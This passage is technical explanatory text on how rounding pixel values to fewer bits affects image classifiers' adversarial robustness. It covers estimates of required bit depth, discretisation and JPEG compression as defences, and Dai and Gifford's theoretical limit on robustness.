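With 64 colours, accuracy on the ColorCNN+ pictures is slightly higher than on the originals, another sign that ColorCNN+ adapts the pictures to the classifier. In the MedianCut column, which is a better guide to everyday software, accuracy falls by 1.4 points at 64 colours and 7.1 points at eight.

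### Predicting how many bits a label needs

Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi estimate how many bits are needed from the size of the smallest adversarial change in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* (2018). They treat the rounding error as random noise, spread evenly over half a quantisation step in either direction. Random noise is far less harmful than a change aimed at the decision boundary, the surface where the label changes. If that boundary is nearly flat around the picture, the tolerable noise is larger than the smallest adversarial change by a factor that grows with √d, where d is the number of pixel values.

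Let r be the smallest amount by which an attacker must be able to change every pixel value to alter the label. The largest step that the label should survive is

Δ = (2 · 0.72/√π) · √d · r,

where 0.72 is a constant they fitted on MNIST for a 1.5% chance of a changed label. The picture then needs about 255/Δ levels if r is measured in levels. For a 224 by 224 colour image with r = 0.1, the formula gives a step of 31.5 levels, which leaves eight levels or three bits.

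Franceschi and colleagues compared the predicted number of bits with the number needed for VGG-19 to keep its label on 8,000 ImageNet pictures. The predictions agreed well with the results, and about three bits were enough for most pictures. The test used levels adapted to each picture and dithering, which scatters the rounding error in a fine pattern and makes it more like the random noise in the theory. Plain rounding produces flat areas with sharp edges, which the theory may fit less well.

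The estimate is not a certificate, because it allows a 1.5% failure rate even if all its assumptions hold and depends on an attack algorithm to find r. If the algorithm misses a smaller adversarial change, the formula predicts too few bits. For a single known picture and rounding rule, running the network once on the rounded picture shows whether rounding changes the prediction. The formula is more useful for explaining why networks tolerate coarse rounding even though tiny targeted changes can fool them.

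### Rounding in front of the classifier

A defender can also round the pixel values of every incoming picture to try to remove an attacker's small changes. A classifier that first rounds to four bits gives the same answer for all pictures that round to the same values. The 16 remaining levels are spaced 17 original levels apart, so a pixel in the middle of its interval can move by up to eight original levels without changing its rounded value.

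When each colour channel is rounded to 16 evenly spaced levels, brightening a picture by one level out of 256 first moves 15 of the original levels (8, 25, 42 and so on up to 246) across a rounding boundary. If a picture's values were spread evenly, about 180 of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image would change by 17 levels each after rounding, and the rest would not change. The chance that none of even 100 such values would cross a boundary is 0.2%. The ℓ2 distance between the original and the brightened picture would grow from 0.22 before rounding to about 0.89 after it.

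Chen, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Understanding Limitations of Pixel Discretization Against Adversarial Attacks*, studied when rounding pixel values to fewer levels can defend a classifier. Their attack used the real rounding to run the network and a smooth function in its place to calculate gradients. On MNIST, rounding to two levels made the classifier much more robust. On CIFAR-10, traffic signs and ImageNet, reducing the colour depth did not substantially improve robustness.

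Whether every rounded version of an image can be checked depends on how many of its pixels lie near a rounding boundary. Most pixels of a handwritten digit are nearly black or nearly white. If an attacker can change each value by up to 0.3 and the boundary lies at 0.5, only pixels between 0.2 and 0.8 can cross it. A digit with ten such pixels has at most 2^10 = 1,024 rounded versions, few enough to check one by one. Chen and colleagues give a certificate for simple data like this. In a CIFAR-10 photograph rounded to four bits, an attacker who can change each value by one level out of 256 can push about 360 values across a boundary, which gives about 2^360 possible results.

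Choosing the levels to suit the data helps only if the pixel values form well-separated groups. For example, if one class of one-pixel images lies near 0.6 and another near 1, rounding to 0 or 1 merges them, while levels at 0.6 and 1 keep them apart. Photographs have few such gaps, so widely spaced levels destroy detail that the classifier needs, and closely spaced ones leave many pixels near a boundary between levels. Chen and colleagues found that levels chosen from the data also gave poor protection against strong attacks.

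JPEG compression has a similar record as a defence. Dziugaite, Ghahramani and Roy (2016) found in *A study of the effect of JPG compression on adversarial images* that it often undid much of the damage from small adversarial changes, but not from larger ones. Those attacks did not take the compression into account. Dziedzic and Krishnan tested a related defence that discards some of an image's frequencies, and an attack designed for it cut accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 0.20%. Attacks designed for five other defences, including colour-depth reduction and random noise, cut accuracy under this same defence to between 1.99% and 4.45%, so keeping the choice of defence secret would not have helped much. *Compression as an Adversarial Amplifier Through Decision Space Reduction* (2026) argues that compression can strengthen attacks.

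### Bit depth and the limits of any classifier

Dai and Gifford (2021), in *Image classifiers can not be made robust to small perturbations*, prove a limit that applies to every classifier, whatever its design. They consider all possible images of n by n pixels with h colour channels and b bits per channel, and any class that contains at most half of them. For a share r of the images in that class to keep their label under every change of a given ℓ2 size, the size must be below both

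√(2 + n·√((h/2)·ln(2/r))) and √(2·ln(2/r)) + 2n√h/2^b.

For r = ½ and colour images of 224 by 224 pixels, the limit is 18.0 at four bits, 13.8 at six and 4.7 at eight. As the bit depth increases, the limit falls towards 1.7 for any image size. For grey images at eight bits, the limit is 3.4, far below the worst-case error of 29 for JPEG at quality 50.

The higher limit at four bits helps a defender only if the attacker must submit 4-bit pictures. If the defender instead rounds incoming 8-bit pictures to four bits, the attacker can still submit any 8-bit picture, so the limit of 4.7 applies to the rounding step and the network together.

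The theorem also does not rule out larger certificates for photographs. Almost all possible images look like random static, and a classifier could be much more robust on the tiny fraction that look like photographs. Because the theorem concerns arbitrary changes, it does not limit certificates for a single kind of change such as brightness.

A classifier can be robust to changes in individual pixel values yet fail under a slight brightness shift, as Dai and Gifford's own example shows. Their classifier adds up all the pixel values and checks whether the total is above or below that of a mid-grey picture. When robustness is measured by the number of pixel values an attacker must change, no classifier can beat it by more than a constant factor as images grow. But the average of a random 224 by 224 colour image almost always lies within 0.003 of mid-grey on a 0-to-1 scale, and brightening by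 one 8-bit level adds 0.004. This would change the label of nearly every random image darker than mid-grey.
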